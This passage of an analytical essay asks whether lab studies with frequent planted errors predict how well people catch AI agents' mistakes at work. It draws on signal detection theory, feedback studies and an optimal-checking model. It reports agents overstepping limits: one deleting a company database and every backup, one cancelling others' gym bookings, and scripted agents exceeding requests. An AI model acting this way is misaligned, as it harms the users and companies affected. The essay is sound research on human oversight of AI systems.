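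These illustrative figures assume that d′ stays at 2, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that reviewers know how rare errors are. Visual search offers a rough check on the size of the shift. Fleck and Mitroff's observers moved their criterion by about 0.8 between 50% and 2% prevalence. The ideal shift at their d′ was a little over 1.0, so they made about three quarters of it. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who made the same fraction of the ideal shift would catch about 32% of errors. But those observers spent under three seconds on a picture of a few objects, so the fraction is unlikely to be exactly the same for someone reading a code change.

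The drop in the hit rate also depends on where the reviewer starts. Between two prevalences p₁ and p₂, the ideal criterion moves by

Δc = { ln[(1 − p₂)/p₂] − ln[(1 − p₁)/p₁] } / d′

The weights given to misses and false alarms cancel out of this formula as long as they are the same in both settings, but they still determine where the criterion starts. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer at 50% prevalence has a c of −1.95, catches 99.8% of errors and wrongly flags 83% of sound items. At 2% prevalence, the criterion moves up by the same 1.95, to 0, but the hit rate falls only to 84%. That is a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 67 when the two mistakes are equally bad. We can therefore infer the direction of the bias in a study from the three premises, but little about its size.

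### How often studies plant errors

One can easily check the first premise by counting the flawed items in the design of each study below. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants finished Python functions with a coding agent. In the second study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants judged answers that an agent had found on the web. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, payments and files. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a panel of three AI agents had given to teaching videos.

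| Study | Item reviewed | Flawed items | Share flawed | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me* | One Python function | 4 of 6 per person | 67% | Planted |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, second study | One finished answer | 6 of 9 per person | 67% | Real agent errors, selected by the researchers |
| Yan | One agent action | 7 of 18 per person | 39% | Scripted |
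| *EduPanel* | One rating by the AI panel | 312 of 1,272 in total | 25% | Planted |

Four studies are too few to describe the whole field, but planted errors were frequent in all of them. The lowest rate, one in four, is more than ten times the 2% that vision researchers use as a typical low prevalence.

The first row needs a qualification. Two of the four flawed functions in *Looks Fine to Me* failed a visible check, with a comment that pointed to the problem, so nobody had to search for those flaws. Half of the functions that passed the checks were flawed.

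Prevalence is harder to count when a system filters what reaches the reviewer. Some of Yan's participants reviewed every action and so met 7 overreaching actions in 18, a prevalence of 39%. Others wrote rules in advance for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and five actions that fell outside the categories ran automatically. Yan's counts imply that all seven overreaching actions fell inside the categories. A participant who set every rule to "ask me" therefore saw 13 requests, 7 of them overreaching, a prevalence of 54%, although the agent took the same actions in both cases. The error rate among the items a person sees rises when a filter passes harmless items without asking and falls when a filter catches obvious failures first.

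Studies of peer review plant errors even more densely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 221 reviewers read a manuscript with eight inserted weaknesses, and another in which 203 reviewers read one with ten major errors. To test AI reviewers, Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Every paper in these three studies contained planted errors, so prevalence was 100% if each paper counts as one item. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, so the results cannot separate the reviewers' sensitivity from their criterion.

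The human reviewers in those trials found only about two of the eight weaknesses and a third of the ten errors. So hit rates can be low even when errors are frequent, and saying that such studies "overstate" detection means only that the hit rate in actual work would be even lower.

Researchers plant errors this often mainly because studying rare ones takes so much of participants' time. *Looks Fine to Me* gave each participant six tasks, two of which had silent defects, meaning flaws that passed the checks. This gave the study 72 chances to observe a hit or a miss. At a prevalence of 2%, each participant would have had to review 100 functions to meet two silent defects. The silent-defect tasks took a little under eight minutes on average, so getting the same 72 chances would have taken about 13 hours of work per person.

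### How often agents fail at whole tasks

The second premise is less secure, because agents given long tasks still fail a lot. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports each model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds on only half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, which a later correction lowered to between four and five hours. Newer models have longer horizons, some too long for METR's current tasks to measure well.

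Someone who gives an agent tasks at the edge of its horizon therefore reviews work with an error prevalence near 50%, about the same as in the experiments. Agents fail less often on shorter tasks. Under the simplest assumption, that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute's worth of human work, it fails about 7% of the time on a task one tenth as long as its horizon. For a 1% failure rate, the task has to be about one seventieth as long as the horizon, or roughly four minutes for a five-hour horizon. Real failure rates will not follow this curve exactly, but it shows how short a task may have to be before errors are rare in the vision researchers' sense.

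OpenAI similarly reported in September 2026 that over half of its research agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A person may step in to answer a question or change the goal, so not every intervention indicates an error. But the figure also leaves out the tasks that failed altogether.

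Live runs in an oversight study support the same conclusion. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants used a web agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the ticket task. Overall, 52% of attempts ended with a wrong result, even though participants could step in and correct the agent. However, the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, and agents have improved since.

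For long tasks reviewed as a whole, studies with errors in half the items may be close to reality, and their hit rates close to real ones. If d′ is 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, lowering the prevalence from 67% to 50% moves the ideal criterion by 0.35, which reduces the hit rate from 91% to 84%.

Progress may change this less than one would expect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an estimate that the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 is about three months. On the constant-risk assumption, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate of a short task, so the second premise will become true of more and more tasks. But people also tend to hand over longer tasks as agents improve, and someone who always assigns tasks near the 50% horizon will keep meeting errors about half the time.

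### The choice of unit

Even when an agent rarely makes an error in any one step, many of its tasks can contain one. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of error, about 26% of 30-step tasks (1 − 0.99³⁰) contain at least one error. With a d′ of 2 and equal costs, an ideal reviewer who judges each step separately uses a criterion c of 2.3 and catches about 10% of the errors, while one who judges whole tasks uses a c of 0.5 and catches about 68% of the tasks with errors. The two reviewers' d′ would differ too, since an error is usually easier to see in one step than in a log of thirty.

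The 26% also assumes that steps are independent, which they are not. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and later steps built on it. If one chooses to count those later steps as flawed too, a failed 30-step task contains about 25 flawed steps. In that case, if 1% of all steps are flawed, only about 1.2% of tasks have failed. A step-level error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a task-level rate of 26% or 1.2%, depending on how errors cluster and which steps count as flawed. Because the study looked only at failed runs, it does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

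Some answers also aren't definitively right or wrong. Voss asked an agent the same ten questions about a large server log in three separate runs. An empty username appeared 13 times in the log, and each run treated it differently, so the runs counted 1,719, 1,720 and 1,721 distinct usernames. Voss considers all three counts defensible. An auditor who accepted only one of them would record an error rate of two thirds on that question, while one who accepted all three would record zero.

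Error rates in a study and a workplace are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same standard. Yan's 39% is a rate per action, so it should be compared with the share of a real agent's actions that go beyond the request, not the share of its tasks that fail. Few people would probably keep using an agent that overstepped in seven of every eighteen actions, so the gap between study and use is probably widest in Yan's study, even though two other studies in the table have higher error rates, at 67% of items.

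Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of checking. Lijo points out that after k audited drafts with no failures, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Establishing a rate under 1% at that confidence takes about 300 audited drafts with no failures. A team that believes its agent's errors are rare may have audited too few drafts to support that belief.

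### Rare, severe failures

Agents often make minor errors, such as returning five recipes when asked for six. Schneier and Raghavan describe more serious failures in *AIs as Modern Genies*. In April 2026, an agent doing routine work at a company deleted the company's database and every backup while trying to get around an obstacle. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings.

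For failures like these, the second premise is very likely true. If agents wiped databases in even 1% of tasks, companies would have stopped using them. But no one can estimate the rate from stories alone, because they don't include how many runs went fine. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* lists several such incidents but concedes that they could be cherry-picked from many cases where the models helped.

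Severity complicates this argument because it moves the ideal criterion in the opposite direction from rarity. If one task in 1,000 ends in disaster and the reviewer counts a disaster as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the two factors almost exactly cancel, as they did with a prevalence of 2% and a severity ratio of 49. An ideal reviewer who knew how much worse a disaster was would have no reason to flag tasks less readily.

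The prediction that people will miss severe failures at work must therefore rest on evidence that people shift their criterion with prevalence even when they should not, because the ideal criterion does not support it. Fleck and Mitroff's observers shifted theirs despite their airport-security instructions, and players of Mitroff and Biggs's phone game missed the rarest illegal items most often even though other illegal items kept appearing. So frequent small failures may not keep an agent's reviewer alert to a severe one.

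The argument is therefore strongest for reviewers who approve single steps or short tasks and for severe failures, although the real frequency of severe failures is unknown. It is weak for ordinary failures in long tasks, where agents still go wrong at about the rate used in the studies.

### Why studies might understate detection

These studies may also understate detection, because participants usually review work they did not ask for, on subjects they may not know, with nothing to lose if they are wrong. The office manager from the earlier example knows all four colleagues and would recognise that one address belongs to another company, but a participant shown the same screenshot would see four plausible names and have no reason to doubt any of them.

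The studies in the table mostly fit this description. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked participants in its second study to imagine that they had given the agent the tasks themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* quotes a participant who found the tasks low-stakes and would have checked more if they had been serious. Skill also made a difference. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. If the people who review agents at work are more like the advanced group, the study's average understates the share of defects they would fix. The complaint about knowledge doesn't apply to the experts in *EduPanel*, but the one about stakes still does.

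Knowledge of the task should raise d′ and higher stakes should lower c, which together can offset a large drop in prevalence. Suppose the reviewer from the transfer calculation, who caught 84% of errors at 50% prevalence, faces 2% prevalence at work. Suppose also that familiarity with the task raises d′ from 2 to 3, and that a miss is now ten times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal c is then about 0.5, and the reviewer catches 83% of errors while wrongly flagging 2% of sound items. The hit rate is close to the study's only because the changes in d′ and c happen to offset the drop in prevalence.

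Nobody has measured how much difference knowledge and stakes make in practice, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect than this suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Work also has pressures that a laboratory lacks. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they accepted output without much thought when they were in a hurry, while participants in the experiment had a set task, no other duties and smart glasses recording where they looked.

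The mammography comparison by Evans and her colleagues is the best available evidence on whether studies with frequent planted errors overstate or understate detection on balance. The radiologists missed more of the same cancers in the clinic, with real patients, than in the session where cancers were common, so real stakes did not make up for the rarity of cancer. But they had the same training in both settings, so the comparison cannot show how detection changes when a study replaces knowledgeable reviewers with people unfamiliar with the task, as many agent studies do.

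A last objection is that the argument depends on participants adjusting to the error rate the researchers chose, and someone who reviews six functions or nine answers has little chance to learn that rate. Participants may instead apply a criterion they formed over months of using agents that mostly worked. If so, the study's hit rate already reflects reviewers who expect few errors, and it would fall much less in a real workplace than the transfer calculation suggests.

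## The case that the effect depends on feedback and expectation

A reviewer can respond only to the error rate they believe in, so they have no reason to change their criterion if errors become rare without their knowing. In many laboratory studies of rare targets, observers find out quickly because the computer tells them after every trial whether they were right. Without this feedback, the low-prevalence effect usually shrinks, and in some tasks people report targets more readily as the targets become rarer.

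### How rarity can widen a category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues named this opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In their first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours that ranged from purple to blue. They judged whether each dot was blue and got no feedback. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share started to fall after 200 trials and reached 6% by trial 351. By the end, these students were calling some colours blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The first group judged each colour the same way throughout.

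The effect still appeared when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly instead of gradually. In another experiment, they asked some students to keep their answers consistent and offered others a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The bonus reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and the request alone didn't reduce it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

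Levari and his colleagues found the same pattern with more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and people acting as an ethics board rejected more ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare.

In signal detection terms, these people lowered their criterion, whereas observers in most visual search studies raise it. But Levari and colleagues did not calculate c or d′, because they thought there was no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue. The answers also changed mainly in the middle of the range, where either answer was defensible. Reviewers of agents see many such cases, like the agent that renamed the manager's budget file without being asked. As an agent's clear errors become rare, its reviewer might start to object to file names and wording that they would once have let pass.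 That would not necessarily help them notice a wrong recipient. This is an inference about agents from studies of dots, faces and proposals.

### Reversing the effect by adding feedback

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, gave people the dot task both with and without feedback. In each version, dots were blue on half of the first 200 trials and 10% of the next 400. They analysed data from 51 people recruited online and counted a "blue" answer as correct if the dot came from the blue half of the range. Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both versions, so feedback reversed the direction of the criterion shift.

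Lyu and her colleagues attribute this to what people can monitor. Without feedback, people know only how often they have given each answer. When targets become rare, they notice that they hardly ever say "blue" any more, may suspect they have become too strict, and relax their criterion. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes, most of which are now false alarms.

An example shows how strongly these two kinds of information pull in opposite directions. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 sees 100 items. At 50% prevalence, they make about 8 misses and 8 false alarms, and flag 50 items. At 10% prevalence, with the same criterion, they make fewer than 2 misses and about 14 false alarms, and flag only 23 items. The table shows the reviewer's results at 10% prevalence if they tried to restore one of the balances they had at 50%.

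| What the reviewer keeps the same | c | Flawed items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion itself | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Equal numbers of misses and false alarms (requires feedback) | 0.72 | 61% | 4% |
| Flags on half of all items (requires no feedback) | −0.87 | 97% | 45% |

Real people probably follow neither rule exactly.

In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, once with feedback and once without, and the order mattered. People who started without feedback widened the category of rounded shapes when these became rare, but people who had just finished the version with feedback did not. The latter group seemed to keep the strict criterion they had learned, even though the next block started with rounded shapes on half the trials. With feedback, people sometimes rejected even the clearest rounded shapes once rounded shapes were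 rare, so the low-prevalence effect is not confined to borderline cases.

### Weaker shifts in more realistic tasks

In tasks closer to real work, removing feedback mostly weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect, but seldom reverses it by making people more willing to report targets. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial similarly made the criterion shift larger.

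In the road-hazard experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues, for example, participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that a driver would have to respond to. Each row of the table represents a different group of 16 people.

| Feedback after each clip | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
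| Right or wrong | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback, neither the rise in misses nor the criterion shift was statistically significant. With so few people, and only 20 hazards each at 4% prevalence, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest shift. Participants in this group also had some information, since they saw their overall accuracy every 60 trials and the experimenters had told them that hazards would be relatively rare.

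Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored each clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). They calculated how dangerous a clip had to be before participants called it a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold was 0.30 higher with full feedback and 0.13 higher without feedback. They suggest that road scenes may vary too much for the category of "hazard" to widen as "blue" did.

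Their analysis is also relevant to severe errors. With full feedback, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. People were better at spotting the worst hazards, but still missed at least twice the share of them when hazards were rare.

Experts respond to feedback too. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, looked for abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. The experimenters lowered the prevalence of these cells from 50% to 20% without telling the participants. With feedback, both groups raised their criterion, though the professionals raised theirs by less. Neither group changed its criterion reliably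 without feedback.

Among participants who started without feedback, the professionals began with a c of 0.37 and the novices with a c near 0. The researchers suggest that the professionals had brought a cautious criterion from their jobs, where abnormal cells are uncommon, though the researchers did not know the rate. This supports the objection that participants in oversight experiments may apply a criterion they formed earlier while using agents that mostly worked.

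Face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, gives less consistent results. Caruso and colleagues report that Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found the low-prevalence effect only when they gave feedback. *You shall not pass* (2020), a study of fake identity cards, compared feedback after every trial, feedback only after errors and no feedback. In its third experiment, people without feedback performed similarly whether mismatched faces were common or rare. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, people of ordinary ability were unexpectedly more accurate at low prevalence, and Lyu and colleagues report that participants who did not know the prevalence became more willing to call two faces different.

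These studies suggest that laboratory experiments with trial-by-trial feedback overstate the low-prevalence effect for jobs that provide little feedback. They are much weaker evidence that people at work become more alert to clear errors as those errors become rare. Reviewers are most likely to widen their category of errors when they have to decide what counts as one.

### Experience against instructions

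Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the mammography comparison missed more cancers in the clinic, where nobody tells them after each mammogram whether they were right. They know from training and experience that cancer is rare. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier blood-cell study in which the experimenters stated the prevalence at the start of each block, and both novices and experts showed the low-prevalence effect without any feedback. The effect therefore depends on people having some reason to believe that targets are rare, and feedback is only one such reason.

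But telling people that targets will be rare does not always produce the effect. Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, and the students still widened the category. The experimenters told Kosovicheva's no-feedback group that hazards would be rare, and the effect was small at most. This may be because both instructions were vague, whereas the blood-cell study gave people an actual rate. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

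*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) compares the effects of experience and instructions. Forty-eight students played firefighters in a smoke-filled virtual building. In each trial they had to remove explosive cylinders and rescue a trapped person. The building held 25 cylinders, which differed only in width, and an average of either two or six were explosive. After training at one of these levels, participants were correctly told whether the number of hazards would rise, fall or stay similar in the test.

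When the test had fewer hazards than training, participants removed more harmless cylinders than when the number stayed similar, even though they knew about the change. So expectations from training can persist despite accurate instructions. The study shows this only for false alarms, because participants missed few hazards in any condition. It doesn't show that people used to rare hazards keep missing them after being told hazards have become common, which is the more dangerous case for agent review. Training was also short, with eight trials on the main day after some practice the day before. An instruction to someone who has used an agent for a year would have to overcome much more experience.

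An experiment with generative AI shows that people rely less on a tool after seeing it make more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

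These differences are small. A participant who expected the tool to keep its success rate, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents from the one-error group to the five-error group, compared with the 20 cents this calculation predicts. Participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool, not success in finding its errors. Participants saw for certain whether each diagram was right, whereas a reviewer at work learns only about the errors that somebody notices.

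### What agent reviewers find out

Laboratory feedback covers hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances, but a reviewer of an agent's work usually gets feedback on only some of these. If they flag an item, someone investigates and soon finds out whether the flag was right. They hear nothing about an item they accept unless it causes trouble, so they can't tell a correct acceptance from an unnoticed miss.

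How often reviewers learn of their misses depends on the work. If they accept code that crashes or fails a test, they may find out within minutes. If they accept a report with one wrong figure, a reader may notice months later, or nobody may notice. In the budget example, the manager learns of the mistake only if the stranger writes back or a colleague asks where the file is. Reviewers therefore get the quickest feedback on errors that were easy to notice anyway, and the least feedback on subtle ones.

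Complete feedback is also impossible in most real jobs because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, anyone who already had the right answers would not need a person to do the task. They add that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback are unknown. The feedback experiments described above don't fill this gap. Kosovicheva's partial feedback told people only about their misses, which is nearly the reverse of what an agent's reviewer learns.

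This allows two opposite predictions about agent oversight, and no study has tested either. The more hopeful one is that reviewers who lack feedback will not raise their criterion much as errors become rare. Someone who checks long research reports and seldom learns whether their judgments were right resembles the blood-cell observers without feedback, whose criterion barely moved. If so, the experiments that found the largest criterion shifts are a poor guide to such work, and a study with frequent errors might only slightly overstate the reviewer's hit rate when errors are rare.

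The other prediction is that reviewers will underestimate how often errors occur. They learn from mistaken flags that they are too suspicious, but they don't find out about most of the errors they miss. Kosovicheva and colleagues raise a similar possibility for drivers, who can often tell when they braked for no reason and may become less likely to respond to real hazards.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks contain an error, and the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The reviewer starts out knowing the true error rate. After each long round of work, they revise their estimate to match the errors discovered, including those they caught, and adopt the optimal criterion for the new estimate.

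| Round | Believed error rate if no misses come to light | Errors caught | Believed error rate if half of misses come to light | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 30% | 7.3% | 39% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 23% | 7.0% | 38% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 19% | 6.9% | 38% |

The agent's error rate is the same in every round. If no misses are discovered, the reviewer catches fewer errors each round, infers that the agent is more reliable than they thought, and becomes even less willing to flag. If half of the misses are discovered, the hit rate settles at 38%. The calculation probably overstates how strongly people respond to the errors they see. Participants in the diagram experiment changed their bids much less than those errors justified, and real reviewers may also guess that they have missed some.

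Which prediction is more accurate probably depends on the reviewer's prior beliefs and their confidence in each judgment. Lyu and colleagues note that people who are confident in their answers don't need outside feedback to estimate how common targets are. A programmer who reads a short code change and feels certain that it is correct will count it as another success for the agent, even if it contains a silent defect. Someone checking a legal summary in an unfamiliar field may lack that confidence, and so learn little about how often the agent errs from accepting the summary.

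Without feedback, it is also harder to notice when an agent gets worse. Some of the blood-cell novices went straight from trials with feedback, in which abnormal cells had become rare, to trials without it, in which half the cells were abnormal again. Their criterion averaged 0.83 over the first 60 trials without feedback and 0.91 over the last 60, so they had not adjusted to the higher rate. The professionals didn't adjust either. If people who review agents behave the same way, a reviewer who learned to trust an agent on short, easy tasks may keep the same criterion after the agent starts on longer ones, where it fails far more often.

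## The case that reviewers check less when errors are rare

A reviewer who thinks an agent seldom makes mistakes can demand stronger evidence before flagging its work, or can put less effort into finding evidence. Some researchers think reviewers miss rare errors mainly because they put in less effort and stop looking sooner. The quitting threshold in visual search is a small-scale version of this, but stopping early saves an observer only a few seconds when there are a dozen objects to check, and it can save someone reviewing an agent's work far more. The office manager could spend five minutes comparing each address in the sharing settings with the company directory, or five seconds reading the agent's note. After fifty tasks without a mistake, the manager may decide that reading the note is enough.

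### Complacency and time on watch

People who supervise automated systems sometimes monitor them too little because the systems usually work. Researchers call this automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Many people who use agents are in this position, since they delegate a task so they can do something else in the meantime.

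Complacency differs from vigilance decline, in which people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them over time. Vigilance decline can happen even when prevalence is constant and the observer has no other work. The low-prevalence effect is a difference in how often people detect rare and common targets, regardless of session length or other work. To separate the three, a researcher would compare the same reviewers early and late in a session, with and without other work, and at two error rates with session length and workload held constant.

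Holding session length constant is hard because rare errors require long sessions. Tiredness may have added to the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's 2% block, which was five times as long as their 50% block. A study of agent review would have the same problem on a larger scale, with hours of work between errors.

The word "complacency" also implies that people check less than they should. Judging whether they do requires knowing how much checking is worth the time.

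### How long to check

Lijo, an independent researcher, works this out in an October 2026 preprint. In the model, an agent's draft contains an error with probability p, and the reviewer decides in advance to check it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, and it describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the target is. Each further minute finds the same fraction of the errors still undiscovered, about 18% if κ is 5 minutes. The first few minutes therefore find the most.

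An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that they miss costs D minutes later, often of somebody else's time. (The preprint uses q for p and c for D, but here c already stands for the criterion.) The reviewer wants to minimise the expected total,

V + p[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))D]

Checking for another minute is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later. After V minutes, one more saves about p(D − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

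V* = κ ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(D − R)

If the agent's error rate is below p†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time it takes, so the best checking time is zero.

In the preprint's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and the loss from a missed error is 600 minutes (ten hours), so p† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to a range of error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors found | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
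|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 98% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The hit rate falls from 98% to 15% as errors become rarer, but the reviewer lets through the same number of errors per 1,000 drafts. This is because the value of another minute of checking depends only on the share of drafts that still contain an undiscovered error. The reviewer should keep checking until that share falls to 0.85%, when another minute of checking saves exactly one minute of later work. This takes 20 minutes if half the drafts start out flawed, and less than one minute if 1% do.

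So a hit rate can fall steeply without any bias, fatigue or carelessness, as it could when the ideal criterion moved. But this reviewer accepts more misses to save time, whereas one who raises their criterion does so to avoid false alarms. The model assumes that the reviewer recognises every error they come across and raises no false alarms.

In this model, a reviewer who finds 98% of errors in a study where half the drafts contain one, but only 58% at work, where 2% do, lets no more errors through at work than in the study. A more reliable agent speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the number of errors left in it until the agent's error rate falls below p†. Making checking easier does reduce that number. If better records of the agent's actions halved κ to 2.5 minutes, a reviewer facing a 2% error rate would check for 3.9 minutes instead of 4.3 and find 79% of errors instead of 58%.

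The constant number of missed errors depends on some of the model's simplifications. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of using up the planned time, missed errors come to 0.60% of drafts at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at a 2% error rate, so the reviewer misses slightly more errors when the agent is better. The logarithmic formula for checking time also fails when the time needed to find an error is less regular. For instance, a programmer with a decisive test only has to choose whether to run it. But whatever the pattern of search, a reviewer who expects fewer errors never gains by checking longer.

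### When the reviewer trusts the agent too much

The reviewer in the table knows the agent's true error rate. Suppose instead that 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer believes that only 1% do. They check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but Lijo calculates an average loss of 33.5 minutes per draft once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are loses only 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds a related model, in which workers' misjudgements of an AI system's capability help determine whether a better system leads to better joint results.

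Lijo tested the prediction about excessive trust using an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A smaller Claude model wrote short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and the reviewer checked them. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

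The main comparison used 40 briefs, 12 of them flawed. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer made lookups on every brief and corrected all 12 errors. When told that the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, made none at all on 29 of the 40 briefs, and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate (95% confidence interval for the difference, 10 to 35 percentage points). Based on the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to missed errors.

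A warning made little difference. In a third version, the reviewer was again given the 3% figure, but was also told to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. It missed 7 of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then looked nothing up.

The software logged every lookup. Across the three versions, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error 20 times and corrected the error each time. All 16 misses came from reviews in which it never looked up such a line. The false error rate changed how much the reviewer checked, but there was no sign that it changed how the reviewer judged what it found.

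But the reviewer did not follow the logarithmic formula. In a separate part of the experiment, Lijo told it the true error rate, which varied between sets of briefs. In 96% of these reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. When 2% of briefs were flawed, it skipped checking about three times out of four, and from 10% upward it always checked everything. It was mostly doing the arithmetic its instructions suggested. In all 20 reviews at 2% where it made one lookup or none, it wrote out the comparison of costs.

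The experiment tested one model on one task, not human reviewers. Few people know an agent's stated error rate or the penalty for missing an error, and even fewer would calculate from them. The main comparison varied the reviewer's belief about the error rate while the true rate stayed at 30%, so it shows the effect of expecting few errors rather than encountering few. At the lowest true rates, the sets of briefs contained at most one planted error, too few to measure a hit rate. The study was also small, and the preprint describes it as able to detect only large effects.

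Some evidence suggests that people also put in less effort when they expect an AI system to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But they still gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was. People who trust themselves that much may reduce their checking less than the model predicts. The experiment also concerned the AI's confidence in a particular claim, and a reviewer who learns over months that an agent seldom fails may respond differently.

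### Paying for vigilance

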